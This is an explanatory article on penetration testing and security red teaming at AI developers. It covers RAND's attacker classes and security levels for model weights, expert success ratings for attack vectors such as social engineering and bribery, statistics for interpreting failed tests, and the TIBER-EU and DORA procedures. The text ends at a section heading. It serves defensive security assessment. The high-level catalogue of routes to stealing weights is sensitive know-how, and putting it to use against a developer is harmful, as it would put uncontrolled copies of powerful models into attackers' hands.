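# Penetration testing and security red teaming of AI developers as measures of how hard their models are to reach

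## What do penetration tests and red team exercises at an AI developer test?

In a penetration test or security red team exercise, an organisation asks outsiders or its own staff to try to break in under agreed rules, so that it can fix weaknesses before a real intruder uses them. Government agencies and banks have long done this, and so do AI developers, the companies that train advanced AI models. The results are among the few direct signs of how much time, money and skill an attacker would need to steal, alter or misuse one of their models.

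### What there is to protect

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called model weights, that training sets. Someone who copies the file can run the model if they also have its architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, which they might be able to work out from the file. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, singled out the weights because they are the product of everything expensive in AI: computing power, data and research. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At 2024 prices, running a copied model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

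Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model outside the developer's control. A customer who wants a chatbot's help with something dangerous has to send the request to the developer's servers, where the developer can log it, block the answer and close the account. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A filter on the developer's servers has no effect on a copy running somewhere else. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, made the same point about models with published weights, whose misuse is harder to monitor because people run them on their own or rented machines. The developer also cannot recall a copy. RAND counted at least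 one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Developers also have know-how that no single file contains. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up to the 2024 report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They report that such techniques halved the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen weights file is useful at once, but it is only one model. A thief who has computers, data and engineers can apply a stolen training method to every later model, though the method is of little use without those resources. Their example is reinforcement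 learning from human feedback, a way of improving a model with people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained the method before its publication could have improved every language model they went on to train.

Weights and insights also leave a company by different routes. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so defenders have a chance to notice the transfer, while an insight may be short enough to explain in a phone call.

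Some intruders may want to alter a developer's systems rather than steal from them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) lists disruption of the systems that train and run models alongside the theft of weights, data and methods. Someone who tampers with training data or training code could affect how the finished model behaves. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft, so a developer could do well on RAND's scale even if no tester has ever tried to corrupt its training process.

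Another target is access to models inside the company. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the service offered to the public, and installations run by other organisations. An employee or intruder with internal access can use a model without copying it, perhaps before its release or without the filters applied to customers. Internal AI tools can also leak information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe growing concern among security staff at AI companies about coding assistants that show restricted material to colleagues who aren't authorised to see it.

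### Kinds of security test

The terms for these tests come from ordinary computer security. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates techniques that find possible weaknesses from techniques that confirm them. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is a rulebook for testing financial firms by imitating real attackers. Five kinds of test matter for AI developers.

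| Test | Goal | Scope | Length | Do the defenders know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | List possible weaknesses | Machines that scanning software can reach | Automated and easy to repeat | As a rule, yes |
| Penetration test | Find out which weaknesses an attacker could use | A defined set of systems | A fixed period | Usually |
| Security red team exercise | Pursue a particular attacker's goal and see whether anyone notices | People, processes and technology across the organisation | At least twelve weeks of active attack under the ECB's rules | No, apart from a small control team |
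| Purple teaming | Let attackers and defenders learn from each other | Selected parts of an attack | As the teams agree | Yes, they take part |
| Bug bounty | Get reports from outsiders in return for payment | Whatever the organisation opens to them | No end date | They know about the offer, though not about each attempt |

Scanning software identifies machines, the services on them and flaws they may have, but it takes a penetration tester to find out whether those flaws can be exploited. Testers can start outside the organisation with public information, or inside it with an ordinary user's account or sometimes an administrator's. At an AI developer, starting inside simulates an attack by a dishonest employee, or by an outsider who has already taken over an employee's login. Scarfone and colleagues point out that testers, unlike attackers, work to a deadline.

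The ECB also objects to relying on penetration tests because they often examine one system in isolation and don't cover a targeted attack from start to finish. A test under its framework begins with intelligence about who might attack the firm and how. The testers then copy those methods against live systems while the firm's defenders, who don't know about the test, work as usual. The test has no pass or fail result. Because of the cost, firms normally test every three years.

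A red team can succeed and still leave most weaknesses undiscovered. Scarfone and colleagues observe that covert testers normally use the most basic flaws that get them in, and often stop at an agreed point, because their purpose is to establish how much damage an attacker could do. An open penetration test is better for a company that wants a list of things to fix, and it is also cheaper and less risky. If the company wants to know whether its staff would notice an intruder on an ordinary day, it has to keep the test secret from them.

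The term "penetration test" sometimes refers to a red team exercise. For example, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law on the cyber resilience of financial firms, uses "threat-led penetration testing" for what is in substance a red team exercise. A "penetration test" in a company document could therefore be either kind of test, and whether the defenders knew about it is a better clue than the name.

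Purple teaming usually comes after the secret phase. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) requires it within ten weeks of the end of the active attack, when the testers and defenders review what happened and explore what the testers could not try. They may also switch to it during the test as a last resort, for instance when the defenders have caught the testers and secrecy cannot be restored. Findings made after the switch are still evidence about the systems, but not about whether the defenders would have noticed the attack.

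Of the five, bug bounties give the company the least control. It sets the rules and decides how much it pays, but it cannot choose who takes part or what they examine. A month with few reports may mean that the systems are secure or that the bounty hunters lost interest.

### Why "AI red teaming" is something else

Many people in AI use "red teaming" to mean testing a model's behavior rather than its developer's security. Testers send the model requests and look for output that is false, dangerous or abusive. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) uses a working definition of structured testing for flaws in AI systems, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. These testers generally start with permission to use the model, as a customer does, and they do not test whether someone could steal its weights.

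Both practices grew out of military war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a war game in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and in RAND's Cold War simulations the red team played the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security in the 1980s. According to Majumdar and colleagues, when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time.

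Older definitions are wide enough to cover both. A glossary from the University at Albany (2019) defines red teaming as any simulation of an adversary's decisions or behaviour whose results are used to improve defences. Practitioners also use the term in different ways. In the interviews behind *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at firms that test other companies' AI systems described simulating adversaries to find technical risks, while a risk management expert compared the job to content moderation done in advance. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's red team covers safety and security together and attacks whole products, so its work includes some of both kinds. The term can also refer to red teaming that uses AI as a tool, which *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) reviews. In *Red-Teaming for Generative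 AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed cases and research and found no settled view of what AI red teaming means or how it relates to the older practice. They warned that offering it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams, which shows how far apart the two communities are. All the AI papers involved an attack on an AI component, while none of the cyber papers did. No AI paper reported the opening stages of a security engagement, such as agreeing terms, scanning and analysing vulnerabilities.

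Sinha and colleagues want the fields to merge. They argue that real attackers will exploit a weakness whether it lies in the model or in the software around it, and that AI testers would gain from security testers' habits, such as written rules of engagement and orderly disclosure. Opponents argue that AI systems differ in kind from software and that imposing a cybersecurity framework would stifle a young field. One fact in their favour is that programmers can often close a security hole with a small code change, whereas many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues accept this but answer that security teams also live with unfixable flaws, for example in computer processors, and manage them with extra layers of defence.

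Their case for joint teams is persuasive, mainly because the two fields overlap. One group of RAND's routes to the weights goes through the model itself or the software built around it, and a tester needs both kinds of skill to try them. But the results still need separate labels. When a developer announces that it has "red teamed" a new model, it is usually reporting how the model responds to difficult requests, which doesn't show how hard the model is to steal.

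### RAND's attackers and security levels

For theft, the common yardstick is RAND's 2024 report. Its authors interviewed 32 experts, among them national security officials and senior staff at leading AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker might advance towards the weights. They admitted a vector if they found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The 38 fall into nine categories:

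- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- AI-specific attacks
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery

Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. Money spent on software defences does nothing about a bribed employee.

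RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should withstand the attacker class with the same number, so SL3 should withstand OC3. The table gives rough upper limits on the people, time and money for a single operation, and its last column lists some of the testing that each level adds to the one before.

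| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Testing at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1: internal reviews |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2: external reviews, bug bounty |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3: ongoing penetration tests, also of buildings; an elite, well-funded outside red team |
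| OC4, standard operations by leading state-level groups | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources | SL4: constant red teaming of the interfaces to the weights; trial attempts to copy the weights out |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | SL5: an active search for unknown flaws |

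The top two classes, OC4 and OC5, differ in frequency as well as size. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and that there are a handful of OC5 operations a year.

The scale does not strictly follow attackers' budgets. An insider has far less expertise and money than a crime syndicate, but both belong in OC3 because the insider's access makes up the difference. RAND grouped them together because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A company could therefore pass a demanding test from outside and still fall short of SL3. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

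A security level also describes an outcome. A system at SL3, for example, "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers. RAND's benchmark for each level is a list of measures that a company can check off and that experts expect to produce that outcome. The benchmark includes two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND states that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They rest on expert judgement, including rough estimates of which attacks each class of attacker could carry out. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder OC5 attackers. Because experts disagree this much about what the measures achieve, a completed checklist is weak evidence of security, and an actual attempt to break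 in provides stronger evidence.

RAND describes SL5 more tentatively, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. In 2024 RAND considered the level out of reach and expected that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design for SL5 buildings in which trained models could run, but the design limits connections to the outside and requires software to stay fixed.

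Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to algorithmic insights in 2026. They kept the five attacker classes, listed 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories, and defined a parallel set of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Six of the vectors are new, including leaks through former employees and people coaxing insights out of staff in conversation. Because an insight can exist in code, documents and a researcher's memory at once, the main defence is compartmentalisation, which reduces the number of people who know the whole. The upper levels would intrude on daily work more than weight security does, with limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company may reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, so a developer that claims a RAND level has to say whether it applies to weights or insights.

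## What can a test show about how hard it is to get in?

A developer can use a penetration test or red team exercise to measure attacker effort, meaning the time, people, money, skill and starting access that an attack needs. The result is fairly clear when the testers succeed, but when they fail, the developer needs some statistics to say even roughly what it has learned.

### What testers can record

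Elapsed time alone is a poor measure of how hard a system is to get into, because a system that nobody attacks will go years without a breach. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead. They borrowed the idea from reliability engineering, which measures how long a machine runs before it fails. The security equivalent is how likely a system is to withstand a given amount of effort. They thought effort should cover the attacker's education, skill and experience as well as the time, money and other resources spent.

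They did not find a way to combine all this into a single number, so it is safer to record the parts separately.

| Quantity | What to record | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Whether the testers reached it, and how far they got if not | Moving the goal during the test |
| Person-weeks | All working time, including reading and planning | Counting only time at the keyboard |
| Cost | Labour, tools and bought services | Leaving out tools the testers already had |
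| Starting access | Accounts, documents and hints, with dates | Forgetting help given midway |
| Time to detection | Time until the first alarm, and until someone acted on it | Treating an ignored alarm as a detection |
| Independent routes | Routes that would still work after repair of the others | Counting variants of one flaw separately |

The number of routes matters because the developer will repair what the testers found. Repairing the only route makes a big difference, but repairing one of five barely hinders an attacker. Testers who stop at their first success don't find out how many routes there are. Two teams working separately can help estimate the number, since finding the same route suggests there are few and finding different ones suggests there are more.

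A company can also write its security requirements in these units. In a keynote talk, Sanders described a messaging system that had to keep all its critical functions working under sustained attack by a "Class-A" red team with three months of planning. It also had to stop 95% of attacks from reaching their objectives for 12 hours and detect 95% of large-scale attacks within ten minutes. An AI developer could require that ten experienced testers with an employee's account fail to reach the weights in three months. Testers can check this requirement, but they can't check a promise that the weights are "secure".

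### Why a success counts for more than a failure

If testers reach the goal, the effort they spent is an upper bound on the effort needed. Someone with the same skill and starting access could do it with that much effort, and probably less, because the testers' total includes attempts that failed.

Testers may fail to get in because there was no route, or because they needed another week, missed something, or kept to rules that a criminal would ignore. Statisticians call such an observation "censored", meaning here that the effort needed to get in is greater than the effort observed. If six people give up after seven weeks, the developer knows that this team needed more than 42 person-weeks on this occasion, but not whether it needed 43 or 43,000.

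In a paper excerpted in Schneier's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Cormac Herley argued that people can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation can establish that an arbitrary system is secure. A break-in can therefore refute the claim that a set of defences is sufficient, but nothing can refute the claim that a particular defence is necessary. Herley concluded that lists of countermeasures can only "ratchet upward". A developer whose red team failed to break in has little basis for removing any of its defences, because even if it switched one off and the next team failed too, a better attacker might have got through.

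A successful test shows that a route exists, but not how reliably it works, since the testers may have been lucky. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. Even a rate that low is little comfort for model weights, because a thief needs to succeed only once and the developer cannot recall the copy.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a developer gives six testers an ordinary employee account and puts a stand-in file where a model's weights would be. The testers reach the file in week 7, and the defenders notice nothing. The effort is 6 × 7 = 42 person-weeks. At $8,000 per person-week, the labour costs $336,000. This excludes the cost of the starting access, which is unknown.

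RAND's OC3 class covers crime syndicates and insiders. An outside group in this class has at most ten experienced professionals working for several months with $1 million. If "several months" means 13 weeks, that is 130 person-weeks, so the testers used about a third of the labour and a third of the money available to such a group. It looks as though an OC3 group could easily have managed the theft.

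But RAND's outside group starts with no access, while the testers started with an account. The group would have $664,000 and 88 person-weeks left to obtain one, and the test did not measure whether that is enough. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* reports expert estimates that an OC3 attacker would have a better than 80% chance of succeeding with social engineering (manipulating staff) against an average technology company. A developer that protects its logins well might be a harder target. A second test that starts with no access would help show whether the group could obtain an account.

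OC3 also includes insiders, who already have an account, but the result doesn't transfer to a lone employee either, because one person working for 42 weeks is not equivalent to six specialists working for seven weeks. The test most closely resembles a real attack in which a dishonest employee helps a professional gang.

Detection would change the result too. Suppose the defenders raised an alarm in week 3, and the exercise's control team told them to stand down so the test could continue. A real intruder might have lost access at that point, after 18 person-weeks. The $336,000 would then be an upper bound only if the defenders didn't respond to the alarms an attacker set off.

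The dollar figure needs the most care when the attacker is a state. RAND notes that people often judge an attack by what it would cost to buy or develop from scratch, such as $500,000 for a way into a particular web browser. State groups maintain such tools and reuse them many times, so one more operation costs them far less than that.

### What repeated failures are worth

Now suppose that the testers fail, and that the developer hires more teams, which fail as well. Let *p* be the chance that one such attempt succeeds, where an attempt is a whole exercise and not a single try at a password. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A large *p* makes a run of failures unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of *n* failures has dropped to exactly 5%:

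*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Failed attempts, with no success | Upper bound on the chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

If testers try once to break in and fail, that rules out almost nothing. Even ten failed attempts in a row are compatible with a 26% chance of success per attempt, and at that rate three real attacks would have a 59% chance of producing at least one theft. To show that a system like the one in Sanders's example stops 95% of attacks, testers would have to fail 59 times in a row. A bank that ran a test every three years, the European Central Bank's usual schedule, would need 27 years to complete ten tests.

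These figures are favourable because they assume that the teams' attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Teams have similar training, use similar tools and work under similar rules, so they tend to miss the same things. In Olovsson and colleagues' experiment, about two thirds of the attacks used standard methods that the attackers mostly knew beforehand, and some attackers apparently got ideas from others even though the rules forbade collaboration. In the extreme case, ten teams that try exactly the same things amount to one attempt, and the bound stays at 95%.

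The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same. At a real company, *p* changes whenever someone repairs a flaw, installs new software or hires a contractor, so last year's failed attempt was against a somewhat different system. Real attackers can also learn from a failed attempt and try again, or wait until defenses are weaker. And the bound applies only to attackers who resemble the testers. If ten teams of six fail, we can't use the formula to limit the chance that a team of a hundred would succeed.

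### Experiments on attacker effort

Olovsson and colleagues ran their experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in early 1993 and believed it was the first of its kind. They let final-year computer engineering students with ordinary user accounts attack a network of 22 workstations that other people were using as usual. Of the 22 people who came to the briefing, 13 took part. Over seven weeks they filed 37 reports of attacks and 25 of breaches, almost half of them in the first days. The administrator knew about the experiment but took only one action that was definitely a response to an attacker.

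Effort was hard to record. Some students reported only the hours they spent interacting with the system and left out planning. Several worked on more than one attack at once and could not divide their time between them. Students using the same method took very different amounts of time, because some had to look up what others already knew. Students who downloaded published tools also benefited from work that nobody's hours included. Automatic logs recorded more than 73,000 commands, but not the students' thinking or anything they did on other machines. Some students also stopped once they had full control of the server, disappointed that it had been so easy.

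Professional testing firms keep better records of their time than students do, but the time they need still depends on their skill and tools. A developer that compares two firms by person-weeks may therefore mostly be comparing how much their testers already knew.

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to propose that an attack has three phases. Attackers first learn about the system, then try standard attacks, and finally have to invent new ones. Jonsson and Olovsson expected breaches to be much more common in the standard phase than in the other two, where they would be rare. In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of a breach in the next hour doesn't depend on how long it has been since the last one.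 Many machine failures follow the same pattern, so Jonsson and Olovsson suggested that reliability engineering methods might work for security.

If they are right, we can calculate how much effort a failed test shows a breach would take. If a breach takes *m* person-weeks on average, the chance that 42 person-weeks of testing produce no breach is e^(−42/*m*), which is about 5% when *m* is 14. So if the six testers in the invented example had failed, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that a breach takes at least 14 person-weeks on average. Even this is optimistic for a well-defended company, which has presumably closed the standard routes. That leaves the phase of invention, for which Jonsson and Olovsson did not report the exponential pattern. A short test might also end while the testers are still learning how the company's systems work.

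Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood proposed measuring "adversary work factor", roughly what this section calls attacker effort, in a paper that dblp lists in the proceedings of *NSPW 2000*. According to course material from Bellevue University, they hypothesised that work factor is "a quantifiable metric" that gives insight into the relative strengths and weaknesses of complex information systems. The same material compares the idea to the way Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation, rates safes partly by how long they must withstand a burglary attempt.

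The comparison is helpful up to a point. A rating in minutes is easy to understand and doesn't imply that the safe is unbreakable. But safes of one model are alike and stay as they were on the day of the test, while each developer's network is unique and changes every day. The word "relative" in the hypothesis also matters, because sending the same team at two versions of a system, with the same starting access, can show which is harder to break into even if neither figure would hold for another attacker.

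### Estimating effort without an attack

Because experiments are expensive, some researchers have tried to calculate attacker effort from the flaws a system is known to have. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, did this at Idaho National Laboratory for a small industrial control system. They distinguished three situations. If the attacker already has a tool for a known flaw, a break-in takes one day on average. If the flaw is known but the attacker has no tool, each try at finding or writing one takes 5.8 days. If no known flaw is usable, someone has to discover a new one. The expected time is an average of the three, weighted by how likely each is:

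*T* = *t*₁*P*₁ + *t*₂(1 − *P*₁)(1 − *u*) + *t*₃*u*(1 − *P*₁)

Here *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ are the expected times in the three situations, *P*₁ is the chance that the attacker has a tool ready, and *u* is the chance that none of the known flaws is usable at the attacker's skill level.

McQueen and colleagues applied the model to the control system before and after security improvements. The table gives the estimated number of days needed to compromise the system's most exposed component.

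| Version | Novice | Beginner | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with 19 known flaws | 55.5 | 13.2 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| After, with 11 known flaws | 79.1 | 15.2 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Hypothetical, with no known flaws | 193.4 | 92.0 | 45.9 | 21.0 |

The expert's figures are simple to reproduce. With 19 known flaws, an expert has about a 60% chance of owning a suitable tool, and needs 1 day with one or 5.8 days without, which gives an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8 = 2.9 days. With no known flaws, the expert must wait for a new one, which takes on average half of a 30.4-day interval. Making a tool adds 5.8 days, for a total of 21.

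Across the whole system, the number of serious flaws that a scanner found fell 86%, from 154 to 21. The most exposed component improved far less, and an attacker will choose the easiest way in. McQueen and colleagues estimate that the time needed to break into that component rose by 13% to 30%, depending on the attacker's skill, although the figures they chart imply 43% for novices. An expert would need less than one extra day. A developer that reports fixing 86% of its findings may therefore be only slightly harder to attack than before, and it needs to know which of the remaining flaws lie on the shortest path to the weights.

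It would be a mistake to use the days themselves as estimates for an AI developer today. McQueen and colleagues wrote that they had not validated them. The researchers chose the one-day figure "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because they could not tell whether the four-hour average from Jonsson's experiments was the total for a team of two or the time each member spent. One expert judged which of 20 sample flaws each skill level could use. McQueen and colleagues also acknowledged that their assumption about how tools are spread across flaws was incorrect. A later paper, *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, set out to correct mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the original.

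Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, measured effort in money, defining the "cost to break" a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. If a company buys a working break of its product, the price is an upper bound on the cost to break, because a criminal could have bought it for the same amount. To get a lower bound, the company offers a reward for every new flaw, repairs each one, and waits until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would have a reason to do so, so the cost to break is now at least the reward. Schechter suggested starting with a low reward and raising it over time, so that the company doesn't overpay for the easy flaws. His precedent was the cryptography company RSA, which had offered up to $200,000 to anyone who broke its keys.

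An open reward for finding flaws is the most promising attempt to learn something positive from the absence of a break-in, because many people with different skills can try for it and there is no deadline. It works only if enough capable people know about the reward, are legally allowed to try, and have no better offer. Schechter had boxed software in mind, which anyone could buy and examine at home. Few outsiders can examine the inside of an AI developer's network, so a bug bounty there mostly prices flaws in the public-facing parts.

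The size of the rewards is also a problem. An unclaimed reward of $100,000 is evidence that breaking in costs at least $100,000, which is a tenth of the OC3 budget. Schechter's own rule of thumb was that a system costing $1,000 to break adequately protects $100 from a thief who wants money, as long as the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. If the model is worth that much, the rule would require an unclaimed reward of about $780 million to show that it is adequately protected from theft.

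### The objection that nobody has validated any of this

In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel surveyed attempts made between 1981 and 2008 to quantify security. He classified them by what they tried to measure, what they assumed and how they checked their results. He found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". Researchers had borrowed techniques from economics, computer science and reliability theory, often with assumptions that had little empirical support in security, and had rarely compared the results with data. He warned that relying on such methods was itself risky.

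The security writer Adam Shostack replied in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* (2010) that the target was too broad. He compared it to asking whether numbers can correctly represent health, which they can't, though many aspects of health can be usefully measured. He preferred a more modest claim, roughly that measurement can make the confidentiality of information "less bad". A commenter named Russell defended the survey, pointing out that Verendel was criticising numbers for security as a whole and had explicitly said he was not rejecting the idea of quantification. Another commenter, Cormac, thought it staggering that so much work had led to no firm conclusion. He blamed researchers for not asking what experiment would prove their hypothesis false, and predicted that a survey in 2019 would find more papers and still no answer.

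Verendel's criticism applies to the exponential model and to time-to-compromise, both of which depend on assumptions that somebody would have to check for each new kind of attacker. It has much less force against a plain test result. Six people reached a certain file from a certain account in 42 person-weeks, and that observation can refute a claim that the same attack needs a hundred person-weeks. Problems arise when a company converts such observations into a security score or a probability of theft. Shostack's health comparison also supports reporting the separate measurements without an overall grade.

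### How tests compare with expert estimates

The main alternative to testing is to ask experts. RAND's 2024 report rates how likely each of the five attacker classes is to succeed with each of its 38 attack vectors. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. The rows below show a selection of these ratings.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
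|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using individual unknown flaws | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Access to networks with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For these estimates, the experts assumed that the target was an average technology company at SL1, the lowest security level, but that it had the relevant defence if a vector was aimed at a specific one. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The score also reflects whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, and it is based on whichever member of the attacker class is best at that attack. For OC3, thirteen of the 38 vectors score 4 or 5.

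Each score is what RAND calls a "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than a strict average, because most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND refined the scores over several rounds and in workshops, and disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted.

The table covers attacks that no tester is allowed to try, such as extortion or an armed break-in, and it lets a developer compare attackers it could never hire. But it contains no information about any particular developer. The rows also can't be combined into an overall chance of theft, because they depend on each other and a skilled attacker chains several together. A test covers far fewer vectors, but it tries them in combination at the actual company.

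Combining test results with RAND's scores can make failures more informative. Suppose five independent OC3 teams try a vector that scores 5 for OC3 against one developer, and all fail. A score of 5 means that each team would have at least an 80% chance of success against RAND's average company, so five failures there would happen less than once in 3,000 times. The developer can be confident that it is better protected than average, but not that it is well protected, because the same five failures are still compatible with a 45% chance of success for the next team.

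RAND gives several reasons its scores may be too low. Most advanced operations go undiscovered for years, and national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of those run by well-resourced states. Opinions converged for OC1 to OC3 but differed much more for OC4 and OC5. They also varied more for bribery, physical access and supply chains than for ordinary hacking. Testing can do the least to settle these disagreements, because a commercial team has neither a state's tools nor permission to bribe anyone.

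## How is an exercise planned and run?

A test result's value depends on decisions the company makes before testing starts. Financial regulators have published the most detailed rules for these decisions, partly so that an authority in one country can rely on a test that a bank ran in another. They wrote the rules for banks, but an AI developer can copy most of the procedure.

### Four published procedures

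The NIST handbook by Scarfone and colleagues gives general advice on ordinary penetration tests, mainly for US federal agencies. The other three procedures cover red team exercises at financial firms. UK regulators have run a scheme called CBEST since 2014, described in the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. In May 2018, the ECB first published TIBER-EU, a framework that countries could choose to adopt. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, made such tests compulsory for many large financial firms in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains DORA's detailed testing rules.

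The ECB has since aligned TIBER-EU with DORA, so firms can use the framework as a handbook for complying with the law. Only the law is binding, and it takes precedence over the framework, according to an ECB supervisory guide (2025).

| Procedure | Force | Length of the active attack | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST handbook | Guidance | No minimum | Once a year may be enough |
| CBEST | Regulators ask firms to take part | About 14 weeks as a guide, including final planning and review | When a regulator asks, when a firm volunteers, or after an incident |
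| TIBER-EU | Voluntary framework | At least 12 weeks | Normally every three years |
| DORA testing rules | Binding on the firms that authorities select | At least 12 weeks | At least every three years for the most important banks |

The last figure comes from a law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), and the ECB may change the interval. Three years would be a long gap for an AI developer, which might move to new data centres and train several models in that time. Scarfone and colleagues suggest running regular, cheaper scans between penetration tests.

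Red team exercises on live systems are complex and risky, so the European Commission requires them only of firms whose importance and technical maturity justify them. A young AI company with obvious gaps in its security would probably learn more from an ordinary penetration test.

### Who takes part

A DORA test has five parties. The control team is a handful of senior employees who manage the exercise and are almost the only staff who know about it. The blue team defends the company's systems and includes staff at its suppliers. The threat intelligence provider is always an outside company and studies who might attack and how. The testers carry out the attack, and a test manager from a public authority follows the exercise from start to finish. CBEST has the same roles under slightly different names.

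Under the ECB framework, the test manager approves the scope, the attack plan and any later changes, and can refuse to recognise the test if the firm breaks the rules. An AI developer that commissions its own exercise has nobody in that position. The Bank of England lists ways a firm might skew a test, such as leaving vulnerable systems out of the scope, tipping off the security staff or pressing the testers for a good result. It expects testers to report such behaviour to the regulator. A developer that wants outsiders to trust its results should give someone outside the company a similar role to the test manager's.

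### The timetable

| Phase | TIBER-EU and DORA | CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation: form the control team, set the scope, hire the providers | Up to 6 months | About 6 weeks |
| Threat intelligence: choose attackers and scenarios | About 4 to 6 weeks | About 10 weeks, including a draft attack plan |
| Attack plan | About 2 to 3 weeks | Begins in the phase above |
| Active attack | At least 12 weeks | About 14 weeks, including final planning and review |
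| Closure | Up to 18 weeks, plus the authority's checks | About 4 weeks |

If a bank used all the time the EU rules allow but attacked for only the minimum twelve weeks, the exercise would take 62 to 65 weeks, not counting the authority's checks. The attack would take up about a fifth of that. The CBEST figures add up to 34 weeks, although the Bank of England finds that projects take around 9 to 12 months on average. At an AI company, the target model might be out of date by the time the report arrives, so it would be safer to define the target as the systems that hold whichever model is newest.

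### Choosing the attacker and the goal

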